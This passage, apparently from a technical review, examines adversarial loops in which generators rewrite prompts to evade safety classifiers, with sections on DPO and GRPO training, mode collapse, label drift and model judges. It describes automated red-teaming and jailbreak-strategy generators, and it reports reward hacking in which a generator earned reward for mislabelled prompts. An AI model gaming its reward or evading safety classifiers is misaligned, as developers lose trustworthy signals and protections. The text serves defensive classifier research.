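With r(x) = −ln p(y|x), the factor exp(r(x)/β) equals p(y|x)^(−1/β). If the starting model was equally likely to write the two rewrites from the example, the trained generator is (0.9/0.2)^(1/β), or 4.5^(1/β), times as likely to write the second as the first. The table adds two more rewrites, with p(y|x) of 0.8 and 0.5, and shows how often the best generator would write each of the four if all were equally likely at the start.

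| β | Odds of 0.2 against 0.9 | Share of 0.9 | Share of 0.8 | Share of 0.5 | Share of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 12% | 13% | 21% | 53% |
| 0.5 | about 20 to 1 | 4% | 5% | 13% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 million to 1 | under 0.0001% | about 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

At β = 1, the generator writes the hardest rewrite most often but still writes the others almost half the time. At β = 0.1, it almost never writes the others, including the one the classifier scores at 0.5, where the classifier is most uncertain and a training example would be useful.

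Published values of β are at the bottom of this range or below it. *CHILLGuard* starts from 0.1, while Deng et al. and Ilin et al. use 0.01. At 0.01, the odds in the example would be about 10⁶⁵ to 1. In practice, generators stay far from this optimum because their training is brief and their learning rates are low. In these projects, the small number of training steps probably preserves variety more than β does, so a team that trains for longer with the same β should expect less varied output.

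Deng and colleagues prove that if β is large enough, the generator and the classifier converge to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone. The condition in their proof can only hold if β is above 8, so the proof does not cover a β of 0.01. The two models may still converge at that value.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains a generator against a model that grades reasoning, proves that with a KL penalty, every text the starting model could write keeps a probability above zero. In theory, the generator therefore never collapses completely. But these probabilities can still be very small, and a batch of 10,000 texts would almost never contain a text with a probability of one in 3.4 million.

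*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that training with a KL penalty keeps outputs with equal reward in exactly the same proportions as in the starting model. If the starting model writes about shoplifting a hundred times as often as about tampering with electricity meters, and the classifier misses both equally, the trained generator will keep that ratio. The penalty can slow the loss of variety but cannot add variety that the starting model lacked.

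### A penalty that adapts to the pair

The developers of *CHILLGuard* argue that a fixed β treats easy and hard pairs alike. Their version of DPO changes β during training. For each pair, they compute the gap

R = β ln[g(w)/g₀(w)] − β ln[g(l)/g₀(l)]

which is large if the generator has already learned to favour the preferred rewrite. In each batch of 16 pairs, they discard the four gaps furthest from a running average and take the mean of the other 12. They then multiply β by

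σ(batch mean) / σ(running average)

Suppose the running average is 0.2. A batch with a mean gap of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.69/0.55, or 1.25, which raises β from 0.1 to 0.125. The penalty tightens because the generator has already learned these pairs. A batch with a mean gap of −0.2 gives a factor of 0.82, which lowers β to 0.082 and lets the generator move further on pairs it has not learned.

The developers' equations give one factor per batch, so an easy pair and a hard pair in the same batch get the same β, although the developers describe this as an adjustment for each example. The adjustment is also mild, since the factor stays below 2 as long as the running average is positive.

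To test the method, the developers trained classifiers on the seed data plus one batch from a generator that was untrained, trained with ordinary DPO, or trained with adaptive DPO. The table shows F1 on the project's test set.

| Classifier size | Untrained generator | Ordinary DPO | Adaptive DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.7 |
| 4 billion | 85.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| 8 billion | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

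For the two larger classifiers, ordinary DPO added 3.0 and 4.4 points, and the adaptive penalty added about one more. Without repeated runs, that one-point difference could be chance. For the smallest classifier, ordinary DPO did nearly five points worse than no generator training, while adaptive DPO did five points better. A weak classifier's errors may be poor guidance for a generator because many of them have trivial causes, but that would not explain why such a small change in β made a ten-point difference.

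The developers also had a language model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, rate the rewrites for naturalness, difficulty and how well they kept the original meaning. With the smallest classifier in the loop, rewrites scored 5.69 after ordinary DPO and 6.18 after adaptive DPO. With the larger classifiers, the differences were only 0.06 and 0.12. The ratings follow the same pattern as the F1 scores, but they are not fully independent because Qwen3-30B-Instruct also voted on the labels of the seed data.

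### Scoring each text against its batch with GRPO

In DPO, the generator learns from a fixed set of pairs. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, the generator writes new texts throughout training and receives a reward for each. Texts with above-average rewards become more likely, and the updated generator writes the next batch. The generator can therefore build on a success immediately, which tests the classifier harder than DPO does.

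GRPO subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. For the four rewrites in the earlier example, the average is 0.658 and the standard deviation is 0.592:

| Probability of "unsafe" | Reward | Reward minus average | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.552 | −0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | −0.435 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.035 | 0.06 |
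| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.952 | 1.61 |

Training makes the last rewrite more likely and the first two less likely, and it leaves the third almost unchanged.

Normalisation keeps the size of the updates stable, but it removes information about how well the batch as a whole evaded the classifier. Suppose the classifier easily catches all four rewrites, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98. The normalised rewards are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The update strongly reinforces the last two rewrites even though the classifier caught them too, and the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 may be noise.

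Some developers use a simpler reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a Microsoft study, used this reward to train a generator to attack a chat model, with a separate classifier judging the answers. If every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, all the normalised rewards are zero and the generator learns nothing from that group. At the start of training in the study, only 39% of the groups contained both successes and failures. A single success among 16 attempts gets a normalised reward of 3.9. Rare successes therefore produce the largest updates, which helps the generator learn quickly but also encourages it to repeat the first attack that works.

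Ilin and colleagues describe using the classifier's loss as the reward, but their printed formula adds up a loss over every word or word fragment in the vocabulary at each position in the text. Developers use that kind of loss to measure the error of a model that predicts the next word. A generator trained on the printed formula would earn reward for text that is hard to predict, whether or not the classifier got it wrong. The description fits the rest of the method much better, so the formula is probably a mistake, and the classifier's loss is the better choice for reproducing the work.

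Their KL penalty also differs from the one in the derivation above because it measures distance from the previous iteration's generator, so the reference point moves with each iteration. If the classifier never changed, each iteration could multiply the odds by the same factor. At β = 1, the second rewrite would be favoured 4.5 to 1 after one iteration, 20 to 1 after two and 91 to 1 after three. Retraining the classifier counteracts this by reducing the reward for old successes, but the penalty does not limit the total distance from the original model. Tava measures the penalty from the original model throughout.

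Ilin and colleagues found that GRPO did not improve on simple fine-tuning. The classifier had an F1 of 0.566 and an AUPR of 0.776 on ToxicChat after training on the GRPO generator's texts, compared with 0.572 and 0.783 after training on the fine-tuned generator's texts. The GRPO generator had learned to earn reward by producing mislabelled texts, so the result reflects the lack of a label check in the reward more than it reflects GRPO itself.

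### How generators collapse

Ilin and colleagues first tried two other reinforcement learning methods. REINFORCE makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does something similar but limits the size of each update. With both methods, the generator quickly collapsed when the rewards in a batch were too similar. It wrote rows of asterisks, the word "and" dozens of times in a row, or nearly identical code comments.

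The researchers distinguish two causes: the generator drifts too far from its starting model, or a few extremely large updates damage it. The output looks the same in both cases. Their examples come from the instruction to write safe prompts. A row of asterisks is safe, so a label check might not remove it. If the classifier flagged it, the loop would correctly count it as a false positive and add it to the training data, but training on it would not help the classifier with real users' prompts.

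GRPO with a KL penalty was more stable, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of normalising the rewards. Deng and colleagues chose DPO over PPO from the start because it is more stable and needs less computation.

The fixed instructions that Ilin and colleagues used may have contributed to the collapse. A generator that always receives the same instruction has to come up with its own subjects and can choose the same one each time. A generator that rewrites seeds gets a new subject with every request. When both members of a pair come from the same seed, the generator also gains nothing by switching to an easier subject.

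Meaningless text is easy to notice, but more often the output stays fluent and becomes repetitive, like the questions about invisibility in the experiment by Perez and colleagues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the training objective. Maximising the average reward favours putting all the probability on the highest-reward outputs. A KL penalty counteracts this tendency but doesn't remove it, so developers have to balance the two by tuning β.

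The right balance depends on the task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on reasoning tasks. At 0.3, a model on one planning task kept all of its original variety and solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On a mathematics task, the model solved only 21% at the same value, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses earlier solutions. Neither study involved a safety classifier, but both suggest that developers cannot simply copy β from another project.

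Tava provides the closest measurement of how an attacking generator loses variety. The generator had 14 billion parameters and was trained using GRPO with a β of 0.005, while the chat model it attacked was trained on the generator's successful attempts. After every update, the generator wrote eight attempts for each of 26 harmful requests. Variety was measured as the average distance between the embeddings of attempts at the same request.

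After 24 updates, the three runs had kept 61% to 63% of their original variety. Over the same period, the share of requests where the first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Near-duplicates rose from under 5% of attempts to between 13% and 21%. Across the three runs, one broad type of approach grew from 14% of early successes to 63% of late ones.

The decline in variety came late. In two of the runs, variety first rose well above its starting level, and none of the checks after 8 or 16 updates met the criterion Tava had set in advance for a clear loss. A team that tested its generator after only a few updates could easily miss the problem.

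Part of the measured loss of variety may be due to length, because the generator's texts grew up to twice as long and the embeddings of longer texts tend to be closer together. When Tava compared texts of similar length, the generator had kept 68% to 72% of its variety. Tava also did not run the experiment with a fixed chat model, so the results do not show whether training the two models together made the loss of variety worse.

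### Ways to keep the output varied

Narrow output matters because the classifier can learn only from the errors the generator finds. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the study that Tava set out to reproduce, found that its generator settled on a few ways of framing requests. The paper suggests that this may be why the chat model the generator trained against remained weak against unfamiliar attacks. Known fixes for GRPO that encourage varied word choice did not help, since a generator can change every word of a request and keep the same approach.

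The obvious remedy is to reward variety directly. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a language model list many different goals, then rewards a generator for pursuing its assigned goal in a way that differs from its earlier attempts. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and remained effective. In a loop that rewrites seeds, the seeds already supply the goals, so only the reward for differing from earlier attempts would be new.

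Such a reward needs a measure of difference. Embedding distance is a poor measure because two texts about different crimes are far apart even if they use the same approach. *CoFiBreak* (2026) instead rewarded its generator for using distinct approaches to the same request, and found 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct approaches that succeeded as the best earlier method.

Adding a second reward can also destabilise training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that a diversity term helped overall but made some runs collapse completely. One of the collapsed runs used the settings that had worked best without the term. The cause is unknown, so a team that adds a diversity reward should expect to retune the other settings.

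Developers can also keep the same reward and vary the source of the text. *Learning to Attack and Defend* proposes training one generator with several different instructions, training against several defending models, and adding attacks from outside the loop, but does not test these ideas. Ming and colleagues already divide the writing among three models. A KL penalty keeps each generator close to its starting model, so several generators with different starting models should produce more varied text than one. However, training several generators takes more compute, and they may all still find the same weakness in the classifier.

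### A growing pool of strategies

As a generator trains against the current classifier, it can also forget what worked against earlier ones. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the generator's weights unchanged. The system keeps a written pool of rewriting strategies and adds to it from public sources and by combining and altering existing entries. It discards new strategies that closely resemble existing ones and admits the rest only if they succeed often enough in a test on a separate model. The classifier's responses then determine which strategies the system tries next.

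Here the developers can see and control the variety of strategies directly. They can count them, remove duplicates and check which ones the classifier still misses. Strategies that have stopped working stay available, so the system can detect whether a retrained classifier has become vulnerable to them again.

To find out which parts of the design matter, Qi and colleagues trained several versions of their classifier with equal amounts of data and computation. The table shows each version's average recall on nine collections of harmful prompts.

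| Source of the training examples | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, written in advance with the final 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New examples each round, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New examples each round, growing pool, no feedback from the classifier to the pool | 91.7% |
| New examples each round, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| New examples each round, growing pool with feedback | 95.0% |

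The fixed dataset and the fixed pool of 200 used the same strategies, so the 2.9-point difference between them comes from writing new examples against the current classifier instead of preparing them all in advance. Feedback from the classifier improved the growing pool's result by 3.3 points. Without feedback, the growing pool did slightly worse than the fixed pool of 200, so growing the pool did not help by itself.

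Recall can also rise because a classifier flags more of everything, and this comparison doesn't include false positive rates for the different versions. The complete system let through nearly all prompts in six collections of ordinary harmless text, so increased flagging is unlikely to explain its 95.0% recall, but it could still explain the other versions' recall.

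## Checking that rewritten examples keep their labels

The loop flags a possible classifier error wherever the classifier's output disagrees with the inherited label. Sometimes the label is wrong instead, as when rewriting turned the request to take a stranger's bicycle into an offer to buy it. Such label drift may affect only a few rewrites in a hundred, but a loop that keeps only the disagreements discards most of the correctly labelled rewrites and keeps nearly all of the drifted ones.

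### Why selecting errors concentrates wrong labels

Suppose the generator produces 1,000 rewrites and the true label has changed in 30 of them. The classifier labels 95% of texts correctly, both among these 30 and among the other 970.

- For 970 rewrites, the inherited label is still true. The classifier gets 5% of them wrong, or 48.5 on average. These are real errors.
- For the other 30, the inherited label is false. The classifier gets 95% of them right, or 28.5, and each correct answer contradicts the false label. The loop counts these as errors too.

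The selected pool therefore has 77 examples, and 28.5 of them, or 37%, have the wrong label, compared with 3% before selection. The classifier misclassifies the remaining 1.5 drifted rewrites, but its answer matches their wrong label, so the loop doesn't select them.

The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because the classifier makes fewer real errors and judges more of the drifted rewrites correctly. The last column of the table shows the share of wrong labels a check would have to catch to bring them down to 10% of the pool, assuming it never discards a real error.

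| Classifier accuracy | Real errors | False errors | Wrong labels in the pool | Share a check must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.0 | 27.0 | 22% | 60% |
| 95% | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% | 81% |
| 97% | 29.1 | 29.1 | 50% | 89% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 29.7 | 75% | 96% |

If d is the share of rewrites that drift and e is the classifier's error rate, the share of wrong labels in the pool is

d(1 − e) / ( d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e )

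This equals one half when e = d. Once the classifier errs less often than the generator changes a label, most of the pool has the wrong label. A check that was good enough in the first round can be too weak by the third, even if neither the check nor the generator has changed. Developers therefore need to tighten the check as the classifier improves.

The 3% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on drifted and undrifted texts. If drifted rewrites tend to become plainly harmless, the classifier will recognise more of them as harmless, and the share of wrong labels will be higher. If they tend to end up near the boundary between safe and unsafe, the share will be lower.

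The relevant accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the generator's rewrites, which can be far below its benchmark score. A classifier that is 99% accurate on a benchmark might be 80% accurate on rewrites designed to mislead it, and then only 11% of the pool would have wrong labels. But training the generator can also raise d, because rewrites can earn reward when their correct label changes.

### When only difficulty earns reward

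Ilin and colleagues left label checks out of the generator's reward. The generator therefore earned a high reward for an unsafe prompt written under the "safe" instruction when the classifier correctly flagged it, and for a harmless prompt written under the "unsafe" instruction when the classifier correctly passed it. It soon produced both kinds. This is reward hacking, because the designers wanted difficult prompts and the generator was rewarded for mislabeled ones.

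The researchers print five of the "safe" prompts from this stage, and most are less blatant than that description suggests. One asks how to manipulate people into thinking something is happening. Others ask about vulnerabilities in internet-connected devices for a research task, or the causes of mass shootings for a history project. "Can you show me how to do it myself?" has no clear label, because the reader can't tell what "it" refers to. So text whose label depends on missing context can also get a high reward.

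Little in the set-up ensured that the generated texts matched their labels. The "safe" instruction was to be respectful and harmless and to write a prompt that sounded as if a person had written it, with no seed text to compare the result with. After a second round of reinforcement learning, the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat fell from 0.566 to 0.470 and its AUPR from 0.776 to 0.694. Both scores were then lower than before the classifier had trained on any of this generator's texts. Wrong labels are the most likely cause, although a loss of variety could also have contributed.

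When curating data, the team checked labels by having several language models vote on each example. It dropped an example if the vote contradicted the label with high confidence, or if the label was "unsafe" and the judges did not find the example unsafe. Running the same kind of vote on the generator's output would have protected the classifier's training data, but the generator would still have earned reward for drifting from the intended labels. The check has to affect the generator's training as well, because otherwise more and more of its output would be discarded.

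### Harm ratings and quality scores

Deng and colleagues use the untrained generator's harm ratings for both purposes. A rewrite of a safe seed passes if it is rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and a rewrite of an unsafe seed passes if it is rated 3 or higher. The researchers also discard rewrites that contain refusal phrases or whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters. The classifier then judges the remaining rewrites, and those it misclassifies go into the training data.

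The middle rating, 3, counts as unsafe. If the model is unsure and answers 3, the check keeps a rewrite of an unsafe seed but rejects a rewrite of a safe one. As a result, most doubtful texts that enter the training data are labeled "unsafe", which could make the classifier flag more harmless requests. The length limit is a weak safeguard because the offer to buy the bicycle is about as long as the request to steal it.

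One of the researchers' examples shows how hard the rating task is. The seed is a crude English insult. The loop selected a German rewrite that translates roughly as a statement that stink bugs know nothing, plus a swear word. It's unclear whether this sentence still insults anybody, though the researchers present it as realistic, noisy language. The loop did not select another rewrite, about arrogant idiots who claim to know everything, that is plainly still an insult.

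Filtering appears to have helped a lot. After one round, the average F1 over six benchmarks was 70.8 with the filtered errors, 64.1 with all the generated text and 63.3 with the seed data alone. However, the filtered set also left out every rewrite that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better labels.

The rating in *CHILLGuard* measures writing quality instead of harm. Each project sorts rewrites into four levels before it builds pairs for training the generator, and the table compares these levels. A score counts as "good" for Deng and colleagues if the harm rating matches the seed's label, and for *CHILLGuard* if the quality score is at least 3.

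| Classifier's output | Score | Deng and colleagues | *CHILLGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the inherited label | Good | Preferred | Preferred |
| Contradicts the inherited label | Poor | Dispreferred, as a fallback | Preferred to a well-written rewrite that the classifier got right |
| Matches the inherited label | Good | Dispreferred | Dispreferred |
| Matches the inherited label | Poor | Not used | Dispreferred, but only against a well-written error |

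If the rating model recognises the offer to buy the bicycle as harmless, Deng and colleagues can use it only as a dispreferred output. *CHILLGuard* counts the same text as a well-written error and puts it in the most preferred level, unless the rating model happens to treat a changed meaning as poor quality.

Wrong labels affect the classifier in *CHILLGuard* less, because it trains on the generator's whole batch, not only on the apparent errors. With a drift rate of 3%, about 3% of the added labels would be wrong, not 37%. The wrong labels are concentrated in the preference pairs instead, where they can train the generator to drift more in the next batch.

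### Comparing the rewrite with its source

Qi and colleagues use a separate model, Gemma-4-31B-it, to compare each rewrite with the original prompt and the expected label. The model judges whether the intent is the same and whether the label still holds, and it drops a rewrite if the task has changed, become vague or gained a new goal. Rewrites also must not add operational details to a harmful prompt or turn a harmless one into a real unsafe request. A harm rating alone is not enough to detect a change of intent. For example, if a request to steal a bicycle becomes a request to forge a receipt, both are "unsafe", but the harm category has changed and the generator has not followed its instructions.

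The "vague" rule would have removed the prompt about doing "it" yourself. A strict check is useful because the system makes up to 20 attempts on each source prompt and stops when the classifier gets one wrong. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of drifting, the chance of at least one drifted text in 20 attempts would be 46%. The search would tend to stop at a drifted text, because an accurate classifier's prediction usually differs from the false label.

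Comparison assumes that the source's label is correct, so a faithful rewrite of a mislabeled source passes the check and keeps the wrong label. Showing the model the expected label may also bias the model toward confirming it.

Ming and colleagues adapt the judge to each new threat. Their staff first describe the threat and where its boundary lies. For gambling, a request counts as harmful if it coaches or encourages betting, while research, news and warnings about gambling do not. The system turns this description into two sets of instructions for the judge. The first is for auditing examples labelled "harmful" and lists the exemptions, so that the judge catches an anti-gambling leaflet that would otherwise enter the data as an attack. The second is for auditing examples labelled "harmless" and lists disguises, such as a betting guide presented as neutral analysis. The researchers found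 that a judge asked a general question about harm tends to flag both kinds of text or clear both, because their wording is so similar.

When a record fails, the generator tries again, and the judge checks the new version using the same instructions. Deleting failures without replacing them would leave fewer examples on the subjects where the generator strays most from the intended label. For example, too much literary framing in a prompt rewritten in classical Chinese can obscure the harmful intent, and the system discards any rewrite that a reader could reasonably take for a discussion of history or literature. Without replacements, such a batch would lose its subtlest examples. The main text gives neither the judge's accuracy nor the share of records it sends back, so it is hard to tell how much the tailored instructions help.

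Both Deng and colleagues and Ming and colleagues check labels before the classifier scores the rewrites. If a judge's decision depends only on the text, checking after scoring leaves the same errors in the pool, and the judge reads far fewer texts (77 instead of 1,000 in the worked example). Developers can then use a stronger judge, but they would still need to check a sample of unselected rewrites to learn how often the generator drifts.

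### How often model judges are right

*CHILLGuard* labelled its seed data by a vote of language models, and the vote matched human labels on 86.4% of a sample. An adversarial loop selects harder texts, and judges do worse on them.

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) took prompts from WildGuardMix, a publicly available safety dataset, that an ensemble classifier had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The dataset marks 70% of these prompts as adversarial. When people relabelled the prompts, they agreed with the existing labels on only 72%, and the disagreements were concentrated among the adversarial prompts.

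The same researchers tested Gemma-3-27B-IT, an earlier model in the same family, on a task close to the one that Qi and colleagues set. The model read a prompt, a person's account of what the user wanted and a generated account, and decided whether the generated account was faithful. On 100 examples, it agreed with an expert 74% of the time, while a second person agreed with that expert 80% of the time. A judge that was right about 74% of texts, with errors independent of the classifier's, would reduce the share of wrong labels in the worked example from 37% to 17%. With the 99% accurate classifier, the share would still be 52%.

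Smaller models are probably worse. Ferrao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B describe the users' intent. The embeddings of its descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with those of human descriptions, compared with 0.62 between two people's descriptions. Deng and colleagues use rating models built on Llama 3.1 8B, as does *CHILLGuard*.

Audits have also found that automatic judges of chatbots' answers sometimes disagree with human labels. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, deliberately including many on which automatic judges had disagreed. After discussion, they still considered 108 answers ambiguous or only partly harmful. On the 132 clear ones, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%).

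*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how selecting answers by a judge's verdict can collect the judge's mistakes. The researchers ran several attacks on chatbots, kept the answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its distribution of ratings supports this reading.) One attack tried up to 10,000 times per request. When real successes are rare, occasional false alarms across that many attempts can account for most of the apparent successes. In the same way, rewrites that no longer match their labels can fill a pool of supposed classifier errors.

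Four other safety judges were, on average, only slightly more accurate than chance on these answers. That result overstates how unreliable they are in general use, because one judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the sample. All four are also older models, and assessing an answer is a different task from assessing a prompt. Developers now have much stronger models available, but they should still test a judge on texts selected by their own loop.

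Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and that different judges often contradict one another. The study measures consistency without correct human labels, so it is better evidence of where judges are unstable than of how often they are wrong. A single accuracy figure for a judge could still hide categories where its checks are unreliable.

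### Whose mistakes the judge shares

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on which other model makes the same ones. The classifier contradicts the inherited label on every text in the selected pool. The judge keeps a text only if it agrees with that label, and therefore disagrees with the classifier. If the judge and the classifier both classify the veiled request for a stranger's bicycle as harmless, the judge treats the label as having drifted and discards a real classifier error.

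Suppose the judge labels 90% of texts correctly. If its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, it discards about 5 of the 48.5 real errors in the worked example. If it instead mislabels half of the texts that the classifier gets wrong, it discards about 24, even with the same overall accuracy. The discarded examples are the ones that both models mislabel, and the fact that a larger model gets them wrong is a sign that they are worth training on.

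Wrong labels can get through when the rating model shares the generator's mistakes. A model that classifies riding off on an unlocked bicycle as harmless may produce such a request when rewriting a safe seed, then rate it as harmless. If the classifier correctly flags the request, the loop adds it to the training data as a false positive. Deng and colleagues' method has this risk because the generator starts from the same model that does the rating. Qi and colleagues use a separate judge, which should reduce the risk.

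Studies outside safety classification disagree on how much it helps to use a model from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models make the same mistake more often if they share a developer or base architecture, and also if both are accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on human preference data and found that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models grading work against written criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge of a different type.

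A judge from another model family is still a sensible choice, but developers shouldn't treat its verdicts as independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same mistakes. To identify those judges for safety labels, developers need examples labelled by people.

### Borderline cases and human review

People disagree on the right label for some texts. Ferrao and colleagues had more than one annotator label some of their prompts, and the annotators' agreement on safe versus harmful had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.55. The annotators used a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and most disagreements were between neighbouring points. A more accurate judge cannot settle such cases, because the right label depends on the developers' policy, and the judge can apply that policy only if somebody has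 written it down.

If developers dropped every disputed text, the classifier would learn little about the boundary, where the loop is supposed to help. Correcting the labels of drifted texts doesn't replace the lost examples either. The offer to buy the bicycle, for instance, is a valid safe example, but the classifier already gets it right.

People cannot read everything a generator writes, but they can read a random sample of the texts the loop selects. If 37% of the selected texts have wrong labels, a sample of 100 will usually give an estimate within 10 percentage points. This is accurate enough to show whether the label check has become too weak for the current classifier.

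A second sample should come from the texts that the judge rejected. Most will be drifted rewrites, but the rest are real classifier errors that the judge also got wrong, and no automatic step in the loop will recover them. Reviewers can also prioritize the categories where a mistake would do the most harm and those where judges' labels conflict. They can add their ruling on a disputed case to the judge's instructions, much as Ming and colleagues do with their staff's description of a threat, so that it applies to every later rewrite of the same kind.

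## Choosing examples and retraining the classifier

After checking the labels, the developers know which rewrites the current classifier got wrong. They then decide which rewrites to add to the training data, whether to train a new classifier or continue training the current one, and how much harmless text to include.

### Errors alone or the whole batch

The classifier already labels most rewrites correctly and with confidence, and these examples change it very little. Let z be the score that the classifier computes for the correct label, and p = σ(z) the probability it derives from that score. Training lowers the loss −ln p, whose slope is

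d(−ln p)/dz = −(1 − p)

Each example therefore raises the correct label's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier already gives that label. An example with p = 0.2 has a strength of 0.8, which is 80 times the strength of 0.01 for an example with p = 0.99.

This is a reason to add only the errors, as Deng and colleagues do. In their comparison, adding the filtered errors raised F1 by 7.5 points, while adding the full set of rewrites raised it by less than one. Ming and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their results, training on hard examples alone gave an F1 8 to 9 points lower than training on a mixture of hard and easy ones.

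The difference probably lies in the rest of the training data. Deng and colleagues add the errors they find to about 2.06 million seed examples, which stay in the training data throughout. The rewrites cover the same subjects as the seeds, so the classifier still trains on plenty of easy examples of each kind. Ming and colleagues respond to threats that are new to the classifier, such as requests for help with gambling, so a batch of only hard examples leaves out the ordinary cases of the new threat. Their new classifier also starts from the base model, which has had no safety training, so it has to learn even the cases that the deployed classifier found easy. For the school's classifier, using only hard examples would mean training on the veiled request for a stranger's bicycle but never on a plain request to steal one.

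The comparison runs also differ in filtering. Deng and colleagues apparently did not filter their full set of rewrites, whereas Ming and colleagues used batches that had already passed a label check. Their full batch did about as well as their mixture. *CHILLGuard* also adds every rewrite, and its smallest classifier gained almost 14 points from the first batch, although its test set comes partly from a similar rewriting process. Easy examples with correct labels therefore seem to do little harm. The poor result that Deng and colleagues got with all their rewrites may come from wrong labels or from the sheer number of texts. Eight rewrites of every seed would make 16.5 million texts, and the original data would be only 11% of the total.

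A team whose seed data covers the same subjects and styles as the rewrites can therefore add only the errors. For a new subject or style, it should add some easy examples too.

Selecting errors can also shift the data towards the classifier's weak spots. In Deng and colleagues' work, English made up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the examples added in the first round, while German rose from under 5% to 35%. Selection may not explain the whole shift, because the generator may have written more German in the first place.

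One classifier's errors may be useful for training another. Deng and colleagues used the data from their half-billion-parameter classifier to train two larger models, which reached average F1 scores of 75.7 and 76.2 in English, compared with 74.9 for the original. They give no scores for the larger models trained on the seed data alone, so the gain may come from the models' size.

Qi and colleagues use both errors and easy examples. If all 20 attempts to turn a source prompt into an error fail, their system keeps the last rewrite, provided the label check accepts it. The original prompt goes into the batch too. As the classifier improves, the batches automatically contain more easy examples.

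### Deciding which examples are hard

A classifier that outputs a fixed probability needs to score each rewrite only once. The classifier of Ming and colleagues is a language model whose first output word is the verdict, and that word can change from run to run. They run it eight times on each record and let it choose the verdict at random according to its own probabilities. Let e be the number of wrong verdicts and c the average probability that the model gave to the verdicts it chose. A record is hard if

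e ≥ 1 or c ≤ 0.8

and easy otherwise.

A single wrong verdict marks a record as hard, so the rule catches many borderline records as well as clear errors. If the correct verdict has a probability of 0.95 in each of the eight runs, the record still has a 34% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95⁸). At 0.9, the chance is 57%. The confidence condition catches records that the classifier got right by luck. If the probability is 0.75, all eight verdicts are right 10% of the time, but the record still counts as hard because its average confidence is below 0.8. Raising this threshold marks more records as hard and enlarges the training set.

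Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, describe a classifier from Ant Group that uses the number of correct verdicts to choose a training method. They run the classifier three times on each example:

- **Three correct verdicts:** they skip the example in later training.
- **One or two correct verdicts:** they build DPO pairs, with a correct output as the preferred one and a wrong output as the dispreferred one.
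- **No correct verdicts:** they train on the correct answer directly and repeat the example more often. DPO would not work here, because the classifier never produced a correct output to prefer.

Skipping the easy examples is less risky here than in Ming and colleagues' experiment, because retraining starts from a classifier already trained on the full dataset of 811,897 examples. But three runs are a coarse test of whether an example is easy, since one that the classifier judges correctly with probability 0.9 still passes all three 73% of the time.

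Liu and colleagues repeat the examples that the classifier always gets wrong, whereas Ilin and colleagues discard the examples with the highest loss. Which policy is better depends on how accurate the labels are. A classifier that is right about a mislabelled example will also score zero out of three, and repeating that example trains it on the wrong label more often. Liu and colleagues can take this risk more easily because they had a language model relabel their data and sent experts the examples where it consistently disagreed with the original labels.

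### Rebalancing around the classifier's errors

On an unfamiliar threat, a classifier often errs mostly in one direction. The original production classifier of Ming and colleagues caught only 42.6% of the unsafe gambling texts in their test set. On prompts that ask a chatbot to play a role, it caught 97.4% of the unsafe ones but also flagged 66.9% of the safe ones. (The test sets include safe traffic that the deployed classifier had wrongly flagged, so its false positive rate on everyday messages would be lower.)

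The hard examples in a new batch are therefore mostly unsafe for gambling and mostly safe for role-play. A batch of hard examples alone would push the new classifier too far the other way. Ming and colleagues keep all the hard records and add some easy ones. Let H be the number of hard records with a given label and E the number of easy ones. For each label, they keep

H + min(ρH, E)

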